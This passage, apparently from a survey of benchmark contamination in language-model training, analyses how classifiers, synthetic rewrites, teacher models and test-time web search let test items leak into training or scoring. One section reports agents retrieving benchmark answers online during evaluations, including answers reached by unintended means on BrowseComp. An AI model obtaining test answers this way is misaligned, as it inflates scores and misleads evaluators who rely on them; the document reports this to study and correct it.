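An experiment in *Gaperon* comes closest to measuring the enrichment factor. Its developers hid 35 items from MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA among 99,965 web pages, each as a separate document with its answer, then ranked all the documents with four quality classifiers. The classifier behind the DCLM corpus placed all 25 MMLU and GSM8K items in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would give those items an enrichment factor of 20, the highest possible at that cutoff. This classifier had been trained to prefer synthetic instructions and popular Reddit explanations,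 which resemble solved exam questions. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, trained to find educational pages, also ranked the items highly, but Gaperon's own classifier, trained on broader judgements of quality, did not rank them especially highly.

Real leaked items may rank lower than the planted ones, because the planted ones lacked the menus, comments and unrelated text of an ordinary page. Presentation affects these scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that reformatting pages in the style of Wikipedia would reverse the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision for about 7% of them.

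Evidence from finished corpora is harder to interpret. The Gaperon paper reports exact matches for 24% of MMLU questions in Olmo 2's training data, which was filtered with the DCLM classifier, and for 1% in Olmo 1's, which was filtered with a different classifier. Stronger filtering may explain part of the rise, but the two corpora also have different sources, and stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" produce false matches.

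*DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, flagged 0.007% of DCLM's filtered pages and 0.009% of FineWeb-Edu's for MMLU. Both corpora had already passed through a classifier, so the figures do not show how filtering changed the density of leaked pages. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared four corpora and found that overlap with BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU, three of its 12 benchmarks, was highest in FineWeb-Edu. However, the matches were with passages, not answers. None of these comparisons measures enrichment directly, which would require counting leaked pages in the same crawl before and after selection.

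### Turning web pages into question-answer pairs

Some pipelines extract the questions and answers from the pages they find. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *MAmmoTH2* to build WebInstruct, a fine-tuning dataset. They trained fastText on 100,000 exam problems from educational websites and 100,000 random pages, then used it to search a crawl. Language models picked the websites most likely to contain questions with answers, and a second search left 18 million pages.

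Another model found question-answer pairs in roughly 30% of these pages and extracted about 5 million. Two models then tidied the pairs and added reasoning steps where an answer had none, producing a final set of 10 million pairs.

This process can make a leaked item much more useful to a model. Suppose the baker question appears in a forum thread of 1,000 words, with the answer several posts further down. The question makes up 2.4% of the thread but 40% of an extracted 60-word pair, where the answer is right next to it, perhaps with a new explanation. The question may also appear more than once, since 5 million candidates became 10 million finished pairs and two models did the rewriting.

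The seeds steer the search towards sites where test items are common. The Gaperon developers, for example, found an educational website that reproduced a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. A search that starts from exam websites would probably find such a page.

Yue and colleagues removed every web page that shared a 10-word sequence with a question or answer in their evaluation benchmarks. The filter ran on the web pages, so it could not check wording that the models introduced later.

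Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on WebInstruct raised its GSM8K score from 36.2% to 68.4% and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 11.2% to 36.7%. Yue and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning, since they included no training data from either benchmark. Practice on millions of solved problems could well improve reasoning. But the n-gram filter cannot be used to count how many of the 10 million pairs were semantic duplicates of test problems, so the contribution of such duplicates to the gains is unknown.

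### Writing new questions from source passages

A model can also write questions that appear on no web page. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a report from Alibaba on a model for industrial purchasing, describes a pipeline that derives questions from facts in technical documents grouped by topic. The model being trained answers each question eight times, and a stronger model grades the answers. If a question's average grade is low, the stronger model writes a correct solution based on the source, and the pipeline adds the question and solution to the training data.

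A new question can duplicate a test item if both come from the same source. In one example from the report, a technical document allows a component's absorption coefficient to change by at most 10% after a set of tests, and the generated question asks whether a component with a 16% decrease passes. An examiner working from the same document could easily write this question with a different number. The two questions would be semantic duplicates by Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, even though each was written without access to the other.

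The developers compared the material they rewrote and the questions they generated with IndustryBench, their own test of 2,049 industrial questions, and removed exact matches. They also ran an n-gram filter against IndustryBench and 13 academic benchmarks. They acknowledge that these checks cannot rule out paraphrases or overlap in meaning.

In a trial with a smaller model, training on questions the model had failed worked little better than training on randomly chosen ones, although selecting failed questions might be expected to concentrate training on the hard topics that a benchmark also covers. On a scale from 0 to 5, answers to held-out questions averaged 2.217 with failed questions, 2.206 with random ones, and 2.159 with documents alone. Most of the small gain over documents alone therefore came from the question-and-answer format.

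IndustryLLM's pipeline chooses passages by topic rather than by search query. If developers used benchmark questions as queries, the passages would be much closer to the sources of the test items, and the generated questions probably would be too. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much contamination this would cause.

### When benchmark errors steer data collection

The IndustryLLM team call IndustryBench a "developmental diagnostic", not a blind test. They cite the limits of their filters and the fact that they had used the model's errors on the benchmark to help decide what training data to build.

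Developers create a feedback loop when they test a model, sort its errors by topic, collect or generate text on the weak topics, train again and retest. The score can become misleading even if no test item enters the training data. If a benchmark covers ten of a hundred topics in a field, the loop directs effort to those ten, and the score rises faster than knowledge of the field. IndustryLLM's score rose from 1.64 out of 3 to 1.80 after continued pretraining and to 2.12 after fine-tuning, when the model was also allowed to reason before answering. The benchmark alone cannot show how much of that improvement would carry over to questions not used during development.

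BETR provides some evidence that optimising for a fixed set of tests lowers performance on others. The model targeted at ten benchmarks did best on those ten but averaged 44.2% on 39 others, compared with 46.3% for a model trained on data from the DCLM classifier and 46.4% for a model targeted at the 39.

The BETR paper argues that most data selection already implicitly targets benchmarks. DCLM, for example, chose the examples for its classifier by testing candidate sets against benchmarks. This may help explain why the classifier ranked planted test items so highly. Text that looks like a test may be good preparation for tests, or the selected data may contain leaked items.

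For near-verbatim leaks, the evidence favours the first explanation. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports that one selection filter beat random selection by 3.11 percentage points, and by 3.16 points when test items that overlapped with the training data were removed. BETR's scores also hardly changed with decontamination. Neither result rules out a contribution from semantic duplicates.

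Competition between developers can strengthen the loop. The Gaperon team decided not to decontaminate their data, partly because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not extensively decontaminated theirs.

### Answers looked up during a test

A model with web access can also find a test item while it is taking the test, and can copy the answer if the search returns it with the question. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that models found the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face for about 3% of questions across three benchmarks. Accuracy on those questions fell once the researchers blocked the site. The problem can be much larger for older tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a medical benchmark, can be retrieved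 from the web.

Looking up an answer inflates that run's score but does not change the model's weights. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators have to record this kind of contamination with each score, because a benchmark's creators cannot guarantee what will happen when someone else runs the test.

Such corrections can be small. Anthropic found 11 answers that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached by unintended means on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure facts online. After the company blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

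The transcript of a run could still contaminate a later model, because it may contain the question, the page with the answer and the final response. A crawler can collect a published transcript, and developers can also train on transcripts directly. If they keep only runs with correct answers, they are especially likely to keep runs that copied the answer.

Parts of an evaluation run can reach the web even if nobody publishes the transcript. Anthropic's 2026 post *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* describes online shops that create a permanent page for each search query, even when no product matches. A model that searches for the details of a test question can therefore leave some of them in a public page title. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a forum post on the same finding, points out that these fragments can accumulate over repeated tests. They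 may reveal part of a search strategy, but they usually won't include the answer.

It is unclear whether any of this material has affected a later model. Fan, Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that models with search tools could answer up to 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without searching. Leaked questions or transcripts in the training data could explain this result, but so could ordinary knowledge of the underlying facts. This route is plausible, but no public study appears to have traced an evaluation transcript into a pretraining corpus.

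## Templates and model-written rewrites of test items

Before training, developers often fit existing datasets into fixed templates, have a model rewrite web pages as lessons or questions, or ask a stronger model to write new material. A template keeps all the words of the baker question, but a rewrite keeps few of them. If a stronger model has memorised the question, training on text it writes may have some of the same effect as training on the question, even when that text contains none of the question's words.

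### Fixed templates around existing datasets

In the early 2020s, researchers built large fine-tuning collections by turning existing datasets into instructions with answers. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, name two well-known examples, P3 and FLAN. A template is a short piece of text with slots, which a program fills from each row of a dataset. Two templates for the baker question might be:

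> Solve this problem and give the answer as a number. [question] Answer: [answer]

> Write a maths problem whose answer is [answer]. [question]

Both versions keep the question's 24 words in order, its three numbers and the answer, 89. All twelve of the question's 13-word sequences remain, so an n-gram filter works as well on the filled-in template as on the original file. Templates have more effect on how many times the item appears in the training data. Ten templates turn one item into ten training examples, and deduplication that deletes only identical documents keeps all ten.

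The harm depends on which part of the dataset goes into the templates. Sainz and colleagues argue that labels from the test split invalidate the result completely. Labels from the training split still allow fair comparisons between models that used the same split, but they rule out any claim that a model solved the task without prior examples. For instance, GPT-4's developers trained it on part of GSM8K's training set, so its GSM8K score is not comparable with the score of a model that wasn't trained on that data.

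Sainz and colleagues expected leaks to be much rarer in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because researchers usually have to document their fine-tuning data. The mislabelled GPQA file in the Soofi S data shows how this safeguard can fail.

### Rewriting web pages as lessons

A template needs a dataset with separate questions and answers, but a language model can rewrite any page. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of rewriting pages in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* and used the best to build FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token dataset. SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, rewrote pages from the web corpus FineWeb using four prompts, which asked for a maths word problem with a solution, a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a table with one question and answer, or a step-by-step tutorial.

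Suppose one of the pages is the forum thread with the baker question and a reply that works out the answer. The rewrites below are invented, but each follows one of the four prompts. The last column gives the longest run of words each rewrite shares with the original question.

| Prompt | Possible rewrite | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | A bakery sells rolls in boxes of 12. On Monday it fills 7 boxes and 5 rolls remain. How many rolls came out of the oven? 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 + 5 = 89. | 4 |
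| FAQ | How do I find the baker's total? Multiply the 12 rolls in a box by the 7 boxes and add the 5 left over, which gives 89. | 3 |
| Table | Rolls per box: 12. Full boxes: 7. Loose rolls: 5. How many rolls are there in total? 89. | 3 |
| Tutorial | Step 1: Multiply the number of full boxes (7) by the rolls in each box (12) to get 84. Step 2: Add the 5 loose rolls to reach 89. | 4 |

All four rewrites keep the numbers 12, 7 and 5 and the answer, so they are semantic duplicates of the test item. A filter that matches 10-word runs would miss them all. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes a more sensitive check of synthetic data, which matches runs of 6 to 13 tokens and accepts more false alarms, but even a six-word window would miss all four rewrites.

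Like IndustryLLM's question generator, the maths prompt can produce a semantic duplicate from a page that never contained the test item. The instruction is to write a word problem based on "numerical data or relationships in the text", so a newspaper profile that gives the bakery's numbers could yield the baker question again. A model trained on the output would then see the question and its answer, not just the facts in the source document.

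Other prompts change an item in different ways. One prompt used to rephrase text for Nemotron-CC calls for up to eight question-answer pairs per page, including problems to solve. Another calls for a condensed version that preserves important values, which should keep the item's numbers intact. In a prompt from the BeyondWeb project, the model's task is to continue a page, and the output contains only the continuation. If the page ends with the baker question, the new text may be a worked solution without the question, so a filter that searches for the question would find no match.

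Rewriting can also increase how often a leaked test item appears in the training data. FinePhrase can contain four versions of the same page, one for each prompt. In their main experiments, Niklaus and colleagues trained on equal amounts of rewritten and original text, both from the same high-quality part of FineWeb, so a leaked page could appear both in its original form and as a rewrite.

### What the 10-gram audit measured

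Niklaus and colleagues checked whether leaked test items could explain their models' higher scores. In a sample of 5 billion tokens from each corpus, they flagged every document that shared ten consecutive words or tokens with an item from their 12 benchmarks. Text rewritten with the four prompts averaged 735 flagged documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the source. The worst combination of prompt and model had 5,991 flagged documents out of 10,546,863 generated, or 0.057%. They concluded that contamination was negligible.

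The audit is good evidence that rewriting did not greatly multiply verbatim copies. It can't show that rewriting removed contamination, because the count of matches falls both when an item disappears and when a model rewords it. Suppose a share v of leaked pages keeps a matching run of words after rewriting, a share w keeps only the task, and the rest lose the item. Then

measured survival = v, but actual survival = v + w.

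If rewriting 1,000 leaked pages yields 100 pages with a recognisable copy of the test item, 700 with a reworded version and 200 with no trace of it, the number of matches falls by 90%, but the number of pages containing the item falls by only 20%. Niklaus and colleagues did not measure how often rewriting leaves a reworded item, but their prompts make a high rate plausible for pages that consist mainly of a question and its solution.

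The fall from 841 to 735 is also hard to interpret because rewriting changes the length of documents. Let s be the share of flagged pages that remain flagged, and r the length of the rewritten text relative to the source. If rewriting creates no new matches, the rate per billion tokens changes by a factor of s/r, which here is 735/841, or 0.87. Then 87% of the flagged pages still match if the rewrites are as long as the originals, but only about 44% do if the rewrites are half as long. In either case, the number of lost matches that were reworded items is unknown.

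The 0.057% figure is a share of the training documents, whereas score inflation depends on the share of the benchmark that has leaked. A benchmark with 1,000 items could appear in full almost six times in 5,991 documents. FinePhrase, at 486 billion tokens, is also much larger than the audited samples. At the average rate for SmolLM2's rewrites (651 flagged documents per billion tokens), it would contain about 316,000 flagged documents.

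The audit can also overstate contamination, because many of these matches may be harmless. More than 80% of the matches involved MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of part of MMLU), HellaSwag or WikiTableQuestions (questions about Wikipedia tables). A match with a source passage, table or stock phrase does not necessarily reveal an answer.

The scores also suggest that verbatim leaks did not drive the gains. On average, HellaSwag accounted for about 30% of matches in the rewritten text, or roughly 220 per billion tokens, compared with about 29 per billion in DCLM, the baseline web corpus. Yet models trained with the rewritten text did worse on HellaSwag than models trained on DCLM, and improved most on the reading test SQuAD. Practice with questions and answers plausibly explains the SQuAD gain, and Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with a closer fit to benchmark formats.

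Some rewrites produced more matches than the source. Rewrites by Llama 3.2 averaged 858 matches per billion tokens, and the average was about 1,900 in REWIRE, an older dataset in which a much larger Llama model rewrote different pages. Shorter documents or a rewriting style that resembles the benchmarks could raise the rate. A model could also be adding benchmark text it had memorised.

A better audit would rewrite pages known to contain test items and count how many of the rewrites still pose or solve the same task. Paraphrase detectors could do some of the counting, but people would need to check a sample.

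### Garbled numbers and missing solutions

The main argument against this concern is that small models often rewrite text badly. Niklaus and colleagues examined 10,000 outputs of the maths prompt from each of six models. Only 57.3% of SmolLM2's equations were correct, and 23.0% of its outputs contained no digits. In a separate sample of 1,000 outputs, 68% had a complete solution.

The baker problem needs two equations. If each independently had a 57.3% chance of being right, both would be right in 33% of rewrites. With Qwen 3, whose equations were correct 78.9% of the time, the figure would be 62%. A rewrite with a wrong result might train the model to give a wrong answer, but it would still expose the model to the question.

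Leaked maths items are probably damaged less often than these error rates suggest, because the rates cover all kinds of pages. For a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, for example, the maths prompt produced a question about who he was, followed by a short biography. A forum thread with a simple problem and a correct calculation gives the model much more to copy.

Larger models may preserve such items better. When Niklaus and colleagues ran the maths prompt on Gemma 3 models of increasing size, the GSM8K score of models trained on the output rose steadily from 10.6 to 14.3. The average over all 12 benchmarks did not keep rising with size. This pattern is consistent with accurate solutions helping with maths in particular, but the solutions could help either as general practice or as reworded test items.

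Rewriting can also remove details of a test item. A summary of a long forum thread may leave out the baker, and a tutorial may explain multiplication without using her numbers. This reduces exposure to the specific answer, although the general lesson could still count as a semantic duplicate.

### Leakage through a teacher model

Even if every source page is clean, the model that writes the synthetic text (the teacher) may have been trained on the benchmark and pass test material to the model trained on its output (the student). Sainz and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, when developers were already training open models to imitate ChatGPT, which could reproduce parts of several benchmarks.

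Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, distinguish two kinds of contamination. In direct contamination, the student model's pretraining data includes the documents the test problems came from. In indirect contamination, the model that generated the student's later training data was trained on those documents and passes on memorised content.

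Suppose a developer uses a teacher model to generate a thousand school maths problems. If the teacher has memorised the baker question, it may reproduce all 24 words, which an n-gram filter would catch. It may instead write about a florist with 12 roses in each bunch, 7 bunches and 5 roses left over. This version keeps the numbers and the answer, but there is no source page to inspect. It is less clear whether the teacher could pass on anything through text about unrelated subjects.

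#### Transfer through answer probabilities

The largest measured effects come from students that receive more than text. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained teachers on GPQA's test questions until they scored between 93% and 100%. They then trained students on a different set of medical questions, MedMCQA, with the loss

L = (1 − α)L_hard + αL_soft.

L_hard measures the student's error against the correct MedMCQA answers, and L_soft measures its distance from the teacher's logits, the raw scores that show how strongly the teacher favours each answer option.

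With α = 1, a tiny two-layer BERT model scored 73.9% on GPQA without training on any of its questions. With α = 0, which removes the teacher, it scored 25.8%, about chance. Even α = 0.1 raised the score to 48.5%. The effect was smaller for more modern models. Llama 3.2 students scored between 30% and 39%, depending on their size, teacher and training questions.

The small BERT model still scored 56.6% when the researchers replaced every answer option with random characters, so the content of the medical questions was not essential. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) offer an explanation in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. They trained students on teachers' soft labels, which are also graded outputs, and found that with enough of these labels a student can reproduce the teacher's behaviour on every possible input, including examples that the teacher memorised and the student never saw.

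For search engines, *Training on the Test Model* (2024) similarly reports that ranking models taught by contaminated teachers often matched or beat models trained in the standard way, even though the students never saw the test data. These experiments show that test data can leak through a teacher, but a student trained on ordinary synthetic text gets only the words the teacher generated, which carry much less information about the teacher than its scores for every option.

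#### Transfer through generated text

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested student models that received only text from their teachers. They fine-tuned two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, on GPQA questions. Each teacher then answered 3,000 general questions unrelated to GPQA and, for a separate test, wrote 3,000 sequences of numbers. The average GPQA-Diamond score of four students rose from 26.3% to 31.1% after training on the general answers and to 29.4% after training on the number sequences.

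A control experiment weakens the result for number sequences. The smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, gained 3.5 points from the contaminated teacher's sequences, but it also gained 2.0 points from those of a clean teacher with no GPQA training, so more than half of the improvement appeared without contamination. The evidence for ordinary text is stronger, because the same student gained 5.1 points from the contaminated teacher's answers and nothing from the clean teacher's. But 5.1 points is only ten of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, and most of the results come from a single training run.

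Even a real gain would not prove that the student had learned test answers. Mansurov and colleagues ran the same experiment with ARC-Challenge, a science test, but trained the teachers only on its training split, so no test items leaked. Qwen3-0.6B still gained 7.3 points from general text. Both gains could reflect better handling of multiple-choice questions. Separating this effect from memorised answers would require training the teacher on some GPQA items and not others.

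The effect may also be limited to closely related models. According to earlier work cited by Mansurov and colleagues, traits pass through number sequences only if teacher and student share a base model. A new model pretrained on another developer's synthetic text would not meet that condition, but it could still learn from questions that the teacher has memorised and writes out.

#### How much memorised text a student inherits

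Research on memorisation gives conflicting estimates of how much specific content survives. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained student models on a teacher model's translations. The students had not seen the original translations directly, yet they memorised more than models of the same size trained on those originals. The increase was 3.4% when measured by exact matches and 57% on a test that extracts memorised text.

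In contrast, *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that the student model inherited very little of what its teacher had memorised. The teacher had memorised 1,955 examples that an ordinarily trained model of the student's size had not, and the student inherited only 18 of them (about 0.9%). Distillation also reduced memorisation overall and improved generalisation.

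The two experiments differ in task and training method. A translation student learns from one output for each sentence, so it can copy any memorised wording the teacher reproduces. The 2026 result is better evidence of dilution in general language modelling. But even a low rate of inheritance could matter if a teacher repeats the same test item across billions of synthetic documents.

Woodward and colleagues ran a rare test for contamination that was not deliberately introduced. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on quantum field theory problems written by Google's Gemini, then tested it on three sets of human-written problems. Two sets came from public textbooks, lecture notes and research papers, so Gemini could have seen them. The third, TPBench, was private. With reinforcement learning, scores rose by 5.6 and 5.9 points on the public sets and 5.7 on the private one. With supervised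 fine-tuning, they rose by 1.3 and 0.4 points on the public sets and 3.3 on the private one.

Woodward and colleagues reasonably conclude that leakage was not a main cause of the improvement, since the gains on the public sets should have been larger if Gemini had passed on many of their problems. However, Gemini wrote at most about a thousand training problems per difficulty level and worked from a list of topics, so it had few chances to reproduce a particular textbook exercise. The student may also have seen the public material in its own pretraining, which would have raised its scores before the experiment began. A stronger test would train a teacher model on half of a benchmark, have it write a large general dataset, train a student on that dataset, and compare the student's scores on the two halves.

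## What filters catch and miss in real training corpora

An n-gram filter's removal count includes only the leaks that the filter detects. To find out how many reworded items remain, researchers have to search the corpus by meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data this way, covering far more text than earlier searches. They chose Olmo because its developers had released the data, and they warn against assuming that it is unusually contaminated.

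### Embed, rank, then judge

The search begins by computing an embedding for every test item and every training text. It then ranks the training texts by their cosine similarity to each item,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u and v are the two embeddings. The crates version of the baker question should rank near the top for the original. So might a different problem about muffins, because embeddings also reflect topic and style. In the second stage, a language model reads the highest-ranking pairs and decides which ones pose the same task.

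Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 1% of Olmo's pretraining and midtraining data, sampling each source in proportion to its size. They also embedded all the data from three post-training stages: SFT, RL, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This gave them roughly 350 million texts to compare with each test item. According to *soft contamination*, a web version of the study, the embedding took about two days on eight GPUs.

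The main targets were 257 tasks from MBPP and 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming-competition site. For each item, the team took either the 100 closest texts or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled pairs of items and texts, and the team used its labels to train two smaller models as judges. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs the first pass had flagged.

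The judges applied different standards to the two benchmarks. For MBPP, a training text counted if it described the same task or a harder one that included it. For CodeForces, a training problem counted if it gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem, which is looser than the study's general definition of a semantic duplicate.

Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest texts, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The team found none for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries generated from logic trees, whose closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.40. Contamination by semantic duplicates therefore varies greatly between benchmarks, and benchmarks of common programming tasks are especially exposed to it.

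Similarity alone would make a poor filter. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8. A filter that removed everything above 0.8 would discard many harmless texts and still miss the duplicates that scored between 0.4 and 0.7.

The 1% sample also misses rare duplicates. If an item has k duplicates in the full pretraining corpus, the chance that at least one falls in the sample is about 1 − 0.99^k. For an item with 100 duplicates, this is 63%, so more than a third of such items would appear clean.

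Published decontamination methods removed at most 6.5% of the confirmed pairs. The Olmo team had already filtered the midtraining data, so the easiest matches there were gone before the search began. The 6.5% therefore describes what a second round of text matching would remove from the remaining leaks, not the share of all leaked items that filters catch.

Most developers who disclose their methods rely on text matching. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and every method described in any detail compared strings or n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens or words. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a check of meaning, and it gave no details.

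### Half of ZebraLogic in the reinforcement-learning data

The search also found exact copies, which an ordinary filter can catch. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles on which the Olmo team reported results. Spiesberger and colleagues checked the ten closest training texts for each puzzle and found at least 49.5% of the test set word for word, with solutions, in the RL data. For puzzles with grids of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. The Olmo team has since fixed the problem.

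An n-gram filter would have flagged these puzzles if the team had run it on the RL data with ZebraLogic in its index. Like the mislabelled GPQA file in the Soofi S data, this leak shows that contamination can come from a gap in coverage, which paraphrase detection would not fix, as well as from a weak matching rule.

It is unclear how much the leak raised Olmo's score. The model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after SFT, 28.4% after DPO and 32.9% after RL. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last increase to the leaked puzzles. But the score had already risen 10.4 points during DPO, where they found no copies, so the last 4.5 points could also come from better reasoning.

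The size of the increase also argues against widespread memorisation. If the leaked puzzles accounted for all of it, and both halves of the benchmark started at 28.4%, accuracy on the leaked half would have been

(32.9 − 0.505 × 28.4) / 0.495 ≈ 37.5%.

A model that had memorised the solutions would have scored far higher. The leak makes the published score an unreliable measure of performance on new puzzles, but it probably inflated the score by a few points at most.

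### Could judge errors produce the duplicates?

A search that accepts one duplicate among 100 candidates is sensitive to false positives. To measure them on MBPP, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled pairs by hand and ran the judge ten times on each. The judge wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs and 5.5% of pairs in which the training text solves only part of the test task.

Suppose an item has no duplicates among its 100 matches, and the judge independently accepts a share f of them by mistake. The chance that the item appears contaminated is

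1 − (1 − f)^100.

This is 99.0% when f = 4.5% and 99.7% when f = 5.5%. After a single pass, errors alone would therefore make nearly every MBPP task appear to have at least one duplicate, even in a clean corpus.

The second pass reduces this problem but would have to be very accurate to remove it. If it rejected nine in ten false positives, f would fall to 0.55%, and a clean item would still have a 42% chance of appearing contaminated.

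Other results from the search are much harder to explain by judge error. About 90% of MBPP tasks had a duplicate at the top of the ranking, where the judge had few chances to make a mistake. In random samples from the closest 0.1% of texts, the judge accepted an average of 40 out of 100. Even if it wrongly accepted 5.5% of the non-duplicates and missed no real ones, about 37 of the 100 would be real duplicates. So the claim that MBPP duplicates are common is well supported, but the figure of exactly 100% is not.

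For CodeForces, wrongly accepting just 1.4% of pairs would make 75.9% of clean problems appear contaminated. The judge accepted none of the 46 hand-labelled pairs that were unrelated or merely shared a technique, but with so small a sample, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. If errors explained the 75.9%, however, only about 1.4% of problems would have a supposed duplicate as their closest match, and the actual share was 28.4%.

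Real duplicates therefore account for much of the CodeForces result, but its exact size is uncertain. The study confirmed 1,150 pairs, an average of 2.5 per problem, so a few wrong decisions could change whether a problem counts as contaminated. The judge also missed 30.4% of the hand-labelled pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

### Where "4 in 10,000" comes from

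Spiesberger and colleagues used the random samples for MBPP to estimate how common semantic duplicates are. On average, 40 of the 100 texts sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates of the item, so

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004,

or 4 in every 10,000 training texts. This figure matters because they used it to set the amount of contamination in one of their training experiments.

The rate applies to a single test item, not the whole benchmark. It assumes that the 100 sampled texts represent the closest 0.1% and that the judge is right about them. It also treats the other 99.9% of texts as clean, although even a very low rate of duplicates among them could add many more. For these reasons and because the judge misses some duplicates, *soft contamination* calls the estimate a conservative lower bound.

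For pretraining data, however, a rate of 4 in 10,000 is probably far too high. The closest 0.1% of 350 million texts is 350,000 texts. If 40% of them were duplicates, each MBPP task would have about 140,000 duplicates. But according to the study's appendix, each task has only "tens to one hundred" across the entire dataset. One hundred in 350 million is about 1 in 3.5 million, which is about 1,400 times lower.

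Applying the rate to all 257 MBPP tasks gives another reason for doubt. If each text matched at most one task, more than 10% of the corpus would be MBPP duplicates. The share would be lower if many texts matched several similar tasks, but still implausibly high for a corpus made largely of ordinary web pages.

A likely explanation is that the team took the closest 0.1% separately from each of the five datasets. Three of these are post-training sets, which together hold only about 2.4 million of the 350 million texts but include many short programming exercises. The RL set has 169,000 prompts, so its closest 0.1% is 169 texts. If 40% of those were duplicates, there would be about 68, which is plausible. If the average of 40 gave all five datasets equal weight, it would mostly describe post-training data.

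The 4-in-10,000 estimate also comes from the benchmark with the most duplicates. It would not fit CodeForces, which has a few confirmed pairs per problem, or MuSR, which has none. It is best read as a rough rate for elementary Python tasks in post-training data, not as a general rate of natural contamination.

### Leaks or common knowledge?

One objection is that many of these duplicates, like the list-flattening function, have nothing to do with the benchmark. One match for an MBPP task on the volume of a sphere is a one-line function in another programming language. Counting such a function as contamination seems to treat ordinary learning as suspect.

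Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort all 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs by type of duplicate. The table gives the percentage of each type.

| How the training text relates to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Restates it almost word for word | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Paraphrases it in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Poses it in another programming language | 0.3 | 7.9 |
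| Poses it in another human language | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Poses the complementary problem | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Poses a more general problem | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Poses a different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

The first four rows, which contain texts that pose the benchmark's own problem, make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. Most of the other texts are the kind that people also use to learn programming. A student who solves one problem with an algorithm and then recognises where else it applies has learned something useful.

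Some CodeForces pairs are clearly disguised copies. In one test problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Alice may only choose a cake tastier than any she has already eaten. A text in Olmo's SFT data has the same players, rules and limits (500 test cases and 5,000 cakes), which two authors are unlikely to have invented independently. The first four rows account for about 312 CodeForces pairs, so at most two-thirds of the 468 problems have a duplicate of this more direct kind.

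Spiesberger and colleagues accept that many duplicates arise independently. But they argue that if researchers use a benchmark to test how well a model handles unfamiliar problems, familiar ones bias the result whether or not someone copied them. The study concludes that such data confounds recent benchmark gains but does not make them illusory.

They also consider the broader objection that developers may want to include every common task in the training data. They call this a valid goal but argue that developers should then say so, because a high score would no longer be evidence of general reasoning. It is also uncertain whether covering enough common tasks would work as well in practice as being able to solve new ones.

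The reply is convincing for claims about general reasoning. It is less convincing against MBPP as a test of whether a model can write simple Python functions, because knowing common functions is a large part of that skill. A CodeForces score depends more on solving new problems, so a reworded copy in the training data distorts it more.

Researchers could separate leaks from common knowledge by writing new tasks of the same type and difficulty, keeping them private, and using the same method to search for duplicates. If the private tasks had duplicates at the same rate as MBPP, common knowledge would explain most of the MBPP result. A higher rate for MBPP would suggest copying.

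The counts are also weak evidence of whether a model could learn the right answer, because the MBPP judge had instructions to ignore any solution in the training text. For example, the one-line sphere function counts as a duplicate, although copying it would fail the test. It appears to be written in C or C++, where dividing 4 by 3 as whole numbers gives 1, so it returns three-quarters of the correct volume.

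### Filters that use retrieval and a judge

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a working filter that resembles the Olmo search. It compares post-training data with 30 benchmarks in four steps:

1. It reduces each training sample to its problem statement and removes template text that recurs across the dataset.
2. It compares the sample with every benchmark question, using both n-gram overlap and embedding similarity, and shortlists the closest pairs.
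3. A language model classifies each pair. It treats a direct copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or a leaked method as contamination, and a similar style as harmless. It also rates the severity.
4. The filter removes samples with severe contamination.

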